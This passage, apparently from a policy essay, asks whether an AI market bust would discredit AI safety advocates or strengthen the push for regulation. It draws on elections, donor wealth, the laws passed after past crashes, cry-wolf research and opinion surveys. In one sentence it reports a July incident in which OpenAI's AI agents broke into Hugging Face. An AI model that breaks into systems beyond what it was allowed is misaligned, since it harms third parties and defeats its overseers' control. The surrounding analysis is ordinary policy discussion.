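Republican leaders, however, mostly campaigned on beating China in an AI race. Public First, a political group that supports stricter AI rules, backed several Republicans who lost and did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. These results may reflect a bad year for Republicans more than the issue of AI.

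Leicht's description therefore fits American politics less well than it did in 2025. Safety policy has more supporters on the left who accept its premise, and some on the right who accept its conclusion. This should make the policy less vulnerable to a bust, although much of the new support is shallow. If a bust stopped data centre construction, people who had voted against data centres might lose interest in AI.

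The safety community also needs Republican support. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto them. Leading the Future's spokesman has already pointed to the 60-vote requirement. A bill could fail if a bust led even a few Republican senators to lose interest.

Timing could make this more harmful. Leicht expected a short opportunity for a serious AI law between the start of the new Congress and the presidential primary season, which he thought would begin in late 2027. If a bust made AI policy seem less urgent for some years, as Todd feared, that opportunity would be lost.

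Leicht also thought that safety rules rarely succeed by themselves and do better when attached to an issue voters already care about. A child-safety law, for example, could require companies to test whether their chatbots deceive or flatter users. Such a rule would probably survive a bust more easily than a ban on superintelligence, because people can support it whatever they think about the speed of AI progress.

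### The route through money

A bust could weaken the safety community without changing anyone's mind, because many of its donors have money in AI. In 2024 Todd noted that Good Ventures, a large foundation, still seemed to hold shares in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. He thought other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall along with AI shares, so donors' wealth could halve.

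He expected noticeable funding cuts, though probably smaller than those of 2023, the year after a cryptocurrency crash. Cuts would end some projects and lower morale. Lower morale could lead to infighting and hostile press coverage, which would lower it further.

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means buying assets that gain value as the problem they care about gets worse. They have more money to spend if AI advances quickly and the danger becomes more urgent, and less if AI slows down and the danger is further away. Todd took some comfort from this, but noted that funding could also fall without much change in AI timelines.

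Mission hedging works when slow progress causes the bust, but it fails badly when interest rates or competition cause it, because donors would lose their money while the danger remained as near as before.

One of Todd's readers argued that safety donors should sell their AI shares anyway, because people who hope to get rich from AI companies have a reason not to slow those companies down. Todd also worried about this conflict of interest, but he thought that avoiding it could be extremely expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market's value to 50%, a donor who had owned a bit of everything would end up with about a tenth as much money as one who had owned only AI shares. Selling also wouldn't protect advocates from looking like alarmists after a crash.

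Donors' potential wealth from AI has since become enormous. Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

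These figures cover giving to all causes, including global health and animal welfare. They don't show how much will go to AI safety, or what share of today's safety budgets comes from AI wealth.

Most of the money hasn't arrived either. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the founders' promises are voluntary and can be withdrawn, and that the shares fell below their offering price within a week.

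If the shares fell to half their offering price, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion. That would be a serious shock to a charity that had already hired people in expectation of more, but it would still be a vast sum for safety advocacy, nearly 900 times what Public First spent on the midterms. If the founders keep their promises and give even a small part to safety, safety funding could grow after a bust. Todd's worry about cuts applies more clearly to groups that rely on other donors or need the money before the founders give it.

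Political campaigning is the clearest example of dependence on AI wealth in 2026. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei, other safety advocates and Anthropic helped fund the group. A bust could leave it with much less money for the 2028 elections.

But its opponents have the same problem. Leading the Future gets its money largely from people who have invested in AI or run AI companies, and whose fortunes would also shrink in a bust. The group also lost a planned $25 million from Brockman when OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. A bust would hurt both funds, so it might not change which side could outspend the other.

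### Who would lose standing

Leicht thought AI developers were the most exposed because they had made the most optimistic predictions on the most public platforms. They had also taken investors' money, which would count against them if the shares collapsed. Amodei's warnings might protect him from the charge that he hid the risks, but they wouldn't help much if people decided he had exaggerated both the risks and the product.

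Independent scientists are in a better position. During the turmoil of November 2026, Channel 4 News called Amodei "Doomer Dario" but treated Hinton, who holds similar fears, as an authority. Its writer asked why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to the science of AI. Hinton answered that there was a "significant chance" AI could exterminate humanity. One friendly interview can't show how the public would treat scientists after a real bust, but Hinton earned his reputation through research long before the boom. A scientist who had promised a particular breakthrough by a particular year would be easier to dismiss.

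Campaigners depend more on voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters' anger about AI more than they feared the industry's spending. As long as that is true, officials will listen to campaigners even if they doubt the campaigners' forecasts. Campaigners who take money from AI companies are more vulnerable, because a scandal or collapse at a company that funds them could damage them too.

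A bust would threaten the budgets of government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, more than their reputations. A fall in share prices wouldn't make their test results less accurate. But Leicht thinks governments support AI because they believe it will be very important, and a minister who stops believing this may see little reason to pay for the tests. Officials would then have less of the evidence they need to tell a financial bust from a real slowdown in AI.

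## The argument that a bust would strengthen the case for regulation

AI companies would lose standing in a bust too, and some people who fear AI think this would be the best chance to restrict it. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, first argued this in October 2024 and developed the argument in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025).

In his account, a crash leaves the companies short of money and their executives distracted. Journalists who used to admire them turn hostile. The public gets angry about the wasted money and the harm the companies have done. Politicians stop listening to AI lobbyists, perhaps because AI money no longer pays for their election campaigns, as Ellen suggested in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a forum discussion from August 2024. For a short time, campaigners can win restrictions that the companies would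 normally block.

Ellen had in mind limits on computing power, rules against scraping data from the internet, worker protections and product liability. He also suggested requiring companies to get approval before selling a model, design it for stated uses, and have independent auditors check their safety tests.

Ellen accepts much of the argument that a bust would discredit the warnings. He expects people to ridicule anyone who talks about powerful AI during the slump, and thinks rules aimed specifically at AGI would become harder to pass. But artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and families targeted by deepfakes (fake images or videos made with AI) have their own reasons to restrict AI companies. They can support a limit on computing power without believing AI could kill everyone.

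### Why Ellen thinks the safety community would waste the chance

Ellen gives four reasons why the safety community couldn't take advantage of a crash:

- Its leading people work inside institutions, advising on how to make AI safe. Ellen thought this was already failing in 2025. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI, and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
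- Its main message, that powerful AI is coming, would fall flat once the companies building it ran out of money.
- Lasting reform needs agreement between groups that often oppose each other, and the safety community is insular and has few people who can build such agreement.
- Reform may also need civil disobedience, which the safety community has no training for and may not want to be associated with. People who do engage in it may distrust the safety community in turn, because some of its researchers and funders have worked with AI companies.

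He therefore wants donors to pay for a movement outside the safety community.

The usual alternative is to wait for a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to frighten people into action. Ellen thinks this is riskier, because an AI that could cause a convincing accident would already be very capable, and its makers might still find support for building supposedly safer versions. He would rather campaign while the industry is weak. But a crash, unlike an accident, gives nobody a new reason to think AI is dangerous.

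In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri suggests a third way to win a ban on advanced AI, by mobilising workers who lose their jobs to it. That plan requires AI that works well enough to replace people, whereas Ellen's could succeed even if AI disappoints everyone.

### What Ellen's readers doubted

Several readers of Ellen's post doubted that a crash would weaken the companies enough. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that AI companies can cut spending on research and training quickly, but a data centre takes years to pay for itself. Data centre owners would therefore suffer most, and computing power would become cheap, which might leave AI companies about as well off as before. Mitchell Porter expected that Google would survive on its own money and that OpenAI and Anthropic would turn to Microsoft and Amazon.

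Ellen called Nesov's point solid and saw another danger in it, that researchers with cheap chips and no pressure to release products might invent better kinds of AI. He agreed that a crash alone wouldn't stop the companies.

This objection seems right to me for the largest companies, and it weakens the argument's claim about political influence. Google and Microsoft made large profits before the AI boom and could still hire lobbyists after a bust.

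Knight Lee doubted that a bust would cause much outrage. He expected people to keep using AI whichever companies failed, so only investors would be angry, and investors are used to losing bets. Ellen replied that many other groups were already angry. Voters' hostility to AI at the 2026 midterms supports Ellen's point, but that hostility grew during a boom, so campaigners may not need a crash to make use of it.

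A crash that spread to the whole economy could hurt efforts to regulate AI. Ellen thought AI companies would be easier to restrict without one, because in a recession donors have less to give and working people find it harder to mobilise.

Ellen also bet on his forecast, as described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. He would win $25,000 from a trader called Marcus if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, and lose $5,000 if it didn't. They defined a crash mainly by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By early 2026, a reader had calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much for Ellen to win, and Marcus asked for his money. Ellen could still be right that investment will collapse, because he thought customers might keep paying even then. But if they do, the companies will be better able to resist regulation.

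### Critics who fear the bubble and reject the extinction warnings

Some of the people best prepared for a bust have no interest in restoring the safety community's reputation. Scherer, who thinks the bubble is the real threat, criticises Bernie Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky and repeating warnings about superintelligence. Scherer understands why Sanders and Yudkowsky might ally, since both support halting data centre construction. But he thinks politicians who accept that AI will soon transform the world end up debating policy on the industry's terms.

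A bust would make Scherer look right, and he could then use his influence to restrict AI companies while telling officials to ignore the extinction warnings.

Scherer's demands are mostly financial. *The AI bubble could burst*, a newspaper article he co-wrote, calls for stronger financial safeguards, more transparency and a commitment not to bail out AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants to stop companies from hiding data centre debt in special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities set up for a single project. For example, a separate entity borrowed the money for Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, so the debt doesn't appear on Meta's books.

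Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who wrote *After the AI Crash* (2026), wants more than tighter financial rules. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he told Hendrix (2026) that he would also end excessive state tax breaks for data centres, limit workplace surveillance, and create a regulator that could treat some digital companies like utilities.

Some of these rules would help with catastrophic risk, but usually as a side effect:

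| Proposed rule | Its main purpose | Possible effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data centre debt | Show who would lose money in a crash | Might slow AI by making it harder to borrow |
| Fewer tax breaks for data centres | Save public money | Might slow construction slightly |
| No bailouts | Make investors bear their own losses | Could end some projects, but rivals might buy the chips cheaply |
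| A digital regulator | Control companies with too much market power | Could test dangerous models if Congress gave it that job |

Ramzanali's plans could also work against Ellen's. Ramzanali wants the government to buy data centres cheaply if their owners go bankrupt, and let researchers use them. This could be a good use of public money, but it would keep the chips running, and Ellen worries about what researchers might invent with them.

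### What Congress did after earlier busts

American history supports the claim that busts lead to regulation, but gives much less support to the idea that this regulation covers the technology investors were excited about.

| Start of the bust | Law | Harm it addressed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Securities Act of 1933 | Companies sold shares without telling buyers important facts | 43 months |
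| October 1929 | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Manipulation and poor disclosure in share trading | 55 months |
| March 2000 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | False company accounts and auditors who approved them | 29 months |
| September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Reckless lending and banks whose failure endangered the economy | 22 months |

Radio was a major technology of the 1920s boom, and shares in the Radio Corporation of America were among the most famous of the period. After the crash, Congress made companies disclose their finances and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets. It also passed a communications law in 1934, but the law's radio provisions largely carried over rules from 1927.

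Electricity is a better precedent for people who want to regulate a whole industry. Samuel Insull's network of electricity companies collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. Three years later, Congress passed a law that broke up large utility holding companies. The law went well beyond disclosure and resembles what Ramzanali wants for technology companies. But it targeted the industry's ownership and finances and did little about the physical dangers of electricity.

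Congress did not act on investors' losses in the internet bust until fraud also came to light. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later. The law made executives certify their companies' accounts and set up a board to oversee auditors, but it did not address what companies could do on the internet.

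One proposal for regulating the internet lost support during the dot-com bust. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law, but by October 2001 its new chairman thought it was too soon for one. The change of president probably mattered more than the bust, but the bust didn't create enough pressure to pass the law.

Bad mortgages had caused the losses in the financial crisis, and Dodd-Frank made lenders check that borrowers could repay them. This suggests that Congress regulates whatever it blames for a bust. If AI shares collapsed because of debt or fraud, Congress would probably pass a law about debt or fraud. It would be more likely to regulate what AI can do if the collapse followed a devastating AI cyberattack.

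The delays are also a problem for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. If a bust had begun in November 2026, the same delays from crash to first major law would put the new law between September 2028 and June 2030. Ellen hopes to use a short period of weakness, but Congress has usually taken years to pass a major law after a crash.

Part of the delay in 2008 came from a lack of ready ideas, according to QOSHE's *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*. Ramzanali told Hendrix that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, existed partly because of an article Elizabeth Warren wrote before the crisis. More ambitious ideas, such as letting post offices offer bank accounts, got serious discussion only years later.

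### Governments may rescue the industry instead

Karthik Tadepalli, another reader of Ellen's post, thought the American government would support AI companies rather than let them fail, especially given competition from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Ellen disagreed but said he might reconsider if military contracts grew or the government offered support on the scale of the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion law passed in 2022 to fund chipmaking and research.

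In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as loans, and covert ones, such as tax relief or looser regulation. A bust could therefore weaken the rules on AI if the government loosened them to support struggling companies.

Financial trouble in an industry can lead to deregulation that makes the problem worse before it leads to stricter regulation. This happened with savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgages. When high interest rates left many of them insolvent, Congress loosened their rules in 1980 and 1982. They made riskier loans, and many failed. Congress had to pass a much larger rescue in 1989, which eventually cost taxpayers $160 billion.

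In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue that something similar was happening in November 2026. The Senate had just approved a bill that they say would speed up data centre construction and leave utilities exposed if the data centres' owners went bankrupt. The White House had also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think this would protect AI developers from having to pay for the damage from attacks such as the one that July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

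Both authors oppose the bill and describe it as unfavourably as they can. President Trump's administration also favoured light regulation before shares fell, so the fall may have changed little. But if the two authors are right about liability, the government was weakening one of the rules Ellen wanted during the kind of market turmoil he hoped would strengthen it.

The argument for a rescue is that AI is strategically important. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for AI infrastructure and mentioned competition with China, although she retreated after a public outcry. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Trump has since floated a government stake in Nvidia. A government that owned part of Nvidia could demand safety measures in return, but it would also lose money whenever it restricted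 the sale of chips.

Rescues are unpopular, however. Horowitz, a conservative, compares the idea to the 2008 bank bailouts. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that Democrats have proposed non-binding resolutions against any AI bailout. Still, refusing to rescue a company is much easier than agreeing on how to regulate it.

### When both arguments are true

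Ellen and Leicht both think a bust could make people angrier at AI companies and less willing to believe in catastrophic risk. This is most likely if the bust seems to come from greed or a stall in progress while people still blame AI for lost jobs, deepfakes and high electricity bills. People could then conclude that the companies had lied about how powerful AI would become and had done plenty of damage anyway.

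Ellen and Leicht disagree mainly about whether the resulting laws would be any good. Leicht fears crude populist rules, while Ellen wants almost anything that restricts the companies. Whether a law would help depends on what it restricts. A strict limit on computing power would constrain a dangerous project even if voters supported it only because they hated data centres, but a law on deepfakes would do almost nothing to stop a company from losing control of a superhuman system.

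Laws written for other purposes can also miss the most dangerous cases. Product liability law mostly covers products that reach customers, but a company could lose control of a model it uses only for its own research. Closing that gap would take a rule about internal models. Few voters who supported a bill because they were worried about deepfakes or electricity prices would notice if Congress dropped that rule from it. The safety community would have to persuade officials to keep the rule when those officials were least inclined to believe its warnings.

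## What research shows about false alarms and support for AI rules

Todd, Leicht and Hashim all worry that advocates will lose their audience if events seem to prove them wrong. Researchers on disaster warnings call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. They have looked for it for more than forty years, mostly among people who live with tornadoes and hurricanes, and still disagree about how large it is.

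### What people do after a false alarm

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Their bodies showed less fear the second time. So a false alarm can make people less afraid, but the experiments don't show whether they would ignore the next warning.

In 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to leave ahead of Hurricane Bertha and, about two months later, Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents and reported in 1998 that the first false alarm had little influence on who left for the second storm. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) list similar findings for floods and tornadoes, and say that much of the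 research on natural hazards found no cry-wolf effect.

American tornado warnings provide more data because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), adjusting for factors such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. Trainor and colleagues cite an increase of 29–40% from Simmons and Sutter's work.

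Casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people took shelter, so Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but they did not perceive more false alarms than people elsewhere did. This suggests that people were not simply noticing false alarms and losing trust in forecasters.

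A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings also notice more of the false ones.

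Few of the study's respondents lived in places with reliable warnings, so it had trouble testing how people respond to them. The average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. An early drop in response, say between the first false alarm and the tenth, wouldn't show up well in such a sample.

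So the evidence from real storms conflicts. The best-known finding that false alarms weaken people's response to warnings comes from casualty data, while the largest survey found no such effect. Even the studies that found an effect don't suggest that people stop listening altogether, since many still take shelter when they hear warnings that are usually wrong.

### Why a mostly wrong warning can be worth obeying

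Suppose a warning has probability p of being right, sheltering costs C, and sheltering prevents a loss of L if the tornado comes. Sheltering is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If 75% of warnings are false, each has a 25% chance of being right, so a person should shelter whenever the harm sheltering would prevent is more than four times the inconvenience. If 90% are false, the harm has to be more than ten times the inconvenience. Death is so much worse than ten minutes in the basement that sheltering makes sense even when warnings are very unreliable.

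The same reasoning suggests that false alarms would weaken support for some AI rules more than others. A duty to report AI accidents is a small burden, so an official could sensibly support it even after several warnings had proved false. A worldwide halt to AI development would be a far larger burden, so officials would need to think the warnings were much more likely to be right before supporting one.

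A listener needs some idea of p to do this calculation. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave people temperature forecasts and asked them each time whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer program advised them, and the experimenters varied how often it recommended salt on nights that didn't freeze. A slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Telling people the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

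The press release for this experiment, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire), presented it as controlled evidence of a moderate cry-wolf effect, from 354 participants. Lim and colleagues count the same experiment as evidence against such an effect. Both readings could be right if people respond to large differences in the false-alarm rate but not to small ones.

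Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2017) found a similar advantage for probabilities in a game with the same kind of costs and losses. Players were more likely to take precautions when forecasters gave them probabilities than when they were flatly told to act. The flat recommendation sounded certain, which made it easier to discredit when it turned out to be wrong. Giving both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster had used the probabilities didn't seem to be a substitute for stating them.

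Some advocates doubt that hedged language can move politicians to act urgently. These experiments can't show whether they're right, because no opponents were telling the players that a 10% risk was practically zero. But the results suggest that advocates can state a probability and still say plainly what they want done.

Keeping quiet is risky too. Trainor and colleagues describe work by Ripberger and others, who found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduce trust in the National Weather Service. Unless their skill improves, forecasters can reduce one error only by making more of the other. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have set a higher threshold for warnings and are now more likely to miss a storm. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit. An AI researcher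 who avoided every claim that might prove wrong would face the same trade-off.

### How AI warnings differ

A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and everyone can see whether the tornado came. Forecasters also issue many warnings, so if a quarter are right, people in tornado country will regularly see or hear about one that saved someone's life. Advocates can't build a record of correct extinction warnings, so they can only earn a track record by being right about smaller things, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

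A warning about extinction may never face a test before the event, and the passing of time can be surprisingly weak evidence against it. Suppose an official is undecided between two views. On one, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, which is Hinton's figure. On the other, it has no chance. Ten years pass and everyone is alive. The first view gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 100%, so the official's probability for the first view falls from 50% to

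0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

If the warning had been of a 90% chance of doom, the same ten years would reduce confidence in it from 50% to about 9%. A confident warning can therefore become a false alarm within a few years, whereas a warning of a 10% risk is almost impossible to refute by waiting. Sceptics can fairly complain about this, and they would need to judge the 10% warning by other evidence, including whether AI had become more capable and whether people had learned to control it.

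Few voters will do this calculation. Some may judge the warning by the share prices of AI companies, because the warning hasn't been proven right or wrong and share prices are a visible result.

Responding to a siren also differs from regulating AI because a person can go to the basement alone, while an AI rule needs officials to agree on it and companies to comply. We can learn little about that kind of cooperation from research on evacuations and shelters.

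### The year-2000 problem

The clearest example of a disputed false alarm is the Y2K computer bug. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, with 1999 as 99. In January 2000, programs might read 00 as 1900 and calculate, for example, that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Banks, power companies and hospitals still relied on much of this old software. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairing it would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide.

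Programmers had been working on the millennium bug for years when the public began to hear warnings that planes would fall from the sky and missiles would launch themselves. Very little happened on 1 January 2000. A system that processed information from American spy satellites failed for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a faulty hospital program gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures were serious for the people involved, but much smaller than the disasters the public had heard about.

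Many people concluded that the Y2K panic had been foolish. Their best evidence is that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less on repairs than the United States and also had few problems. Many small businesses that did nothing carried on as usual. The Australian economist John Quiggin used comparisons like these to argue that governments had overspent and that organisations could have left many systems alone and fixed them if they failed.

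The people who did the repairs reasonably reply that the bug was real and caused trouble before 2000. A grocer in Warren, Michigan, sued the supplier of his cash registers in 1997 because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. The countries that spent little weren't a fair comparison, because they relied less on old custom-built software and could use repairs that American companies had written for customers worldwide. The Russian and American governments also cooperated, stationing officers together in Colorado over the new year so that a glitch in either country's early-warning system wouldn't start a nuclear war.

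Both sides are probably partly right. The warnings were correct about the Y2K bug, and repairs prevented many failures. But the wilder predictions were wrong. If unrepaired software had threatened civilisation, the least prepared places should have suffered much more than they did. Governments had mostly stopped worrying about a catastrophe by late 1999, although the public was slow to hear this. People will see the quiet new year as a false alarm if they compare it with the wildest predictions, but as a job well done if they compare it with what the engineers were saying at the end.

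A law that prevented an AI disaster would lead to the same argument. If there were also a bust, people could say that the disaster never came because the money ran out first. Researchers could reduce the confusion by testing AI models with their safeguards turned off, much as engineers set clocks forward. This would work for a cyberattack but not for a superhuman system, which might be too dangerous to test that way.

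The comparison with Y2K is also imperfect because programmers knew how to fix two-digit years, while nobody has a method for controlling superhuman AI that most experts expect to work.

### Did people say the same about trains?

Critics sometimes accuse the AI safety community of repeating an old mistake. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is worried about AI, checked whether people had believed this.

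She found plenty of fear about trains and electricity, but nobody who had seriously argued that either would kill everyone. Victorian doctors thought that the speed and shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. New Yorkers had good reason to fear electricity after overhead wires killed several people, including a lineman named John Feeks, who died in public view in 1889.

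Hastings-Woodhouse's nearest match was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the idea and explained why it wouldn't happen. She looked for a similar consensus that AI is safe and couldn't find one. Many leading AI researchers are among those raising the alarm.

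Her search refutes Guo's examples, but it covered only a few technologies, chosen mostly because critics often mention them. Nanotechnology may be a closer precedent. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines could consume all life on Earth, and nobody has come close to building one. A single case like this shows that a technically informed person can make this kind of claim about a technology that then develops quite differently, though it doesn't show that today's warnings are wrong.

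Hastings-Woodhouse also looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. She asked for examples on Twitter, where fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and no reply met her standard. This is weak evidence that no such predictions exist, because her followers mostly share her concerns. She did find premature proposals. In 2023, for example, a nonprofit called The Future Society suggested strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, a class it thought could pose an existential risk. Companies had already released models above that level without disaster.

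Hastings-Woodhouse argues, rightly, that calling for a precaution is different from predicting a catastrophe. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But an official who reads that a class of models might threaten humanity, and then uses one to write emails, may not care about the difference. She also wrote that if AI that could disempower humanity hasn't arrived within about ten years, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf.

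### Does support for rules depend on near dates?

A cry-wolf effect would matter less if people wanted AI rules for reasons unrelated to how quickly AI is progressing.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a closely related experiment in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by a given year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth saw no date. Nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three messages made people more concerned about unemployment from technology but did not change which policies they supported. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised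 worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because readers found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

This result counts against the view that short timelines win public support. But the messages did little to change when people expected job losses, so the experiment shows the effect of hearing a date rather than believing it. A bust might change people's beliefs far more than a short paragraph in a survey. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because with about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups for a yes-or-no question is nearly six percentage points. And the experiment was about jobs, so people might react differently to a date for human extinction.

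Other information does change policy views. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that a positive message about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI. People seem to respond more to what AI will do to them or their surroundings than to the year experts expect it.

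Surveys also find support for strict rules among people who don't expect superhuman AI soon. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 U.S. adults, respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer than AI that matches experts, but nearly three-quarters still wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents also preferred oversight like that for medicines to self-regulation by companies, according to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and so has an interest in such results, but independent surveys also find broad support for regulation.

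In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, thought its effects were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. It didn't depend on whether they were on the left or the right.

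If a bust made AI look like a failed product, people might think it less risky. But they might also decide that the experts had no idea what AI would do next, and people who find AI unpredictable want more safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American survey data from 2023 that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while those who trusted the government were more inclined to. A bust that destroyed trust in the companies might therefore increase support for restrictions, unless it also destroyed trust in the government.

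But these studies mostly measure whether people support a rule, not whether they would make it a priority. Someone can want superhuman AI to be strictly regulated but not expect such AI until 2060, and vote based on food prices instead. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, only 28.4% of respondents expected artificial general intelligence at all, and most of those thought it was more than 20 years away. The study suggests that such expectations could lead to too little investment in long-term safety. Todd had a similar fear, that the public would agree with the advocates but see no urgency.

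Public opinion shifted as AI visibly improved. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on repeated American surveys, found that people became more concerned about AI between 2021 and 2023 and came to expect sentient AI sooner. Support for banning technology related to AI sentience rose over the same period. By 2023, 49% thought AI development was too fast and only 2.5% thought it too slow, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. These results fit the idea that faster progress creates support for rules. But ChatGPT was released during this period and raised other concerns, such as cheating at school and job security, so the surveys can't separate the effect of faster progress from the effect of encountering the technology.

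Local officials in the United States moved in the same direction between surveys in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 2023. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but Republicans shifted noticeably towards majority support over that period. Officials who changed their position because they were impressed by a chatbot might change back if later ones were disappointing, but repealing a rule already in force would take more effort than ignoring a proposal.

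Many of these officials also said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they would have to rely on someone else to explain what a bust meant. The reputation of expert advisers therefore matters more to officials than to the public, most of whom seem to want AI rules whatever the experts forecast.

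## How the safety community answered claims that AI had stalled, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, critics repeatedly announced that AI had stalled or was about to disappoint everyone. None of these episodes was a bust, but they show how people who worry about AI explain themselves when events seem to go against them. Their replies were mostly of four kinds:

- "The trend continues": the critics have misread a temporary problem, and AI is improving about as quickly as before.
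- "Slower is still fast": progress may have slowed, but AI will change the world soon anyway.
- "The risk does not depend on it": an AI that people can't control would be dangerous whenever it arrived.
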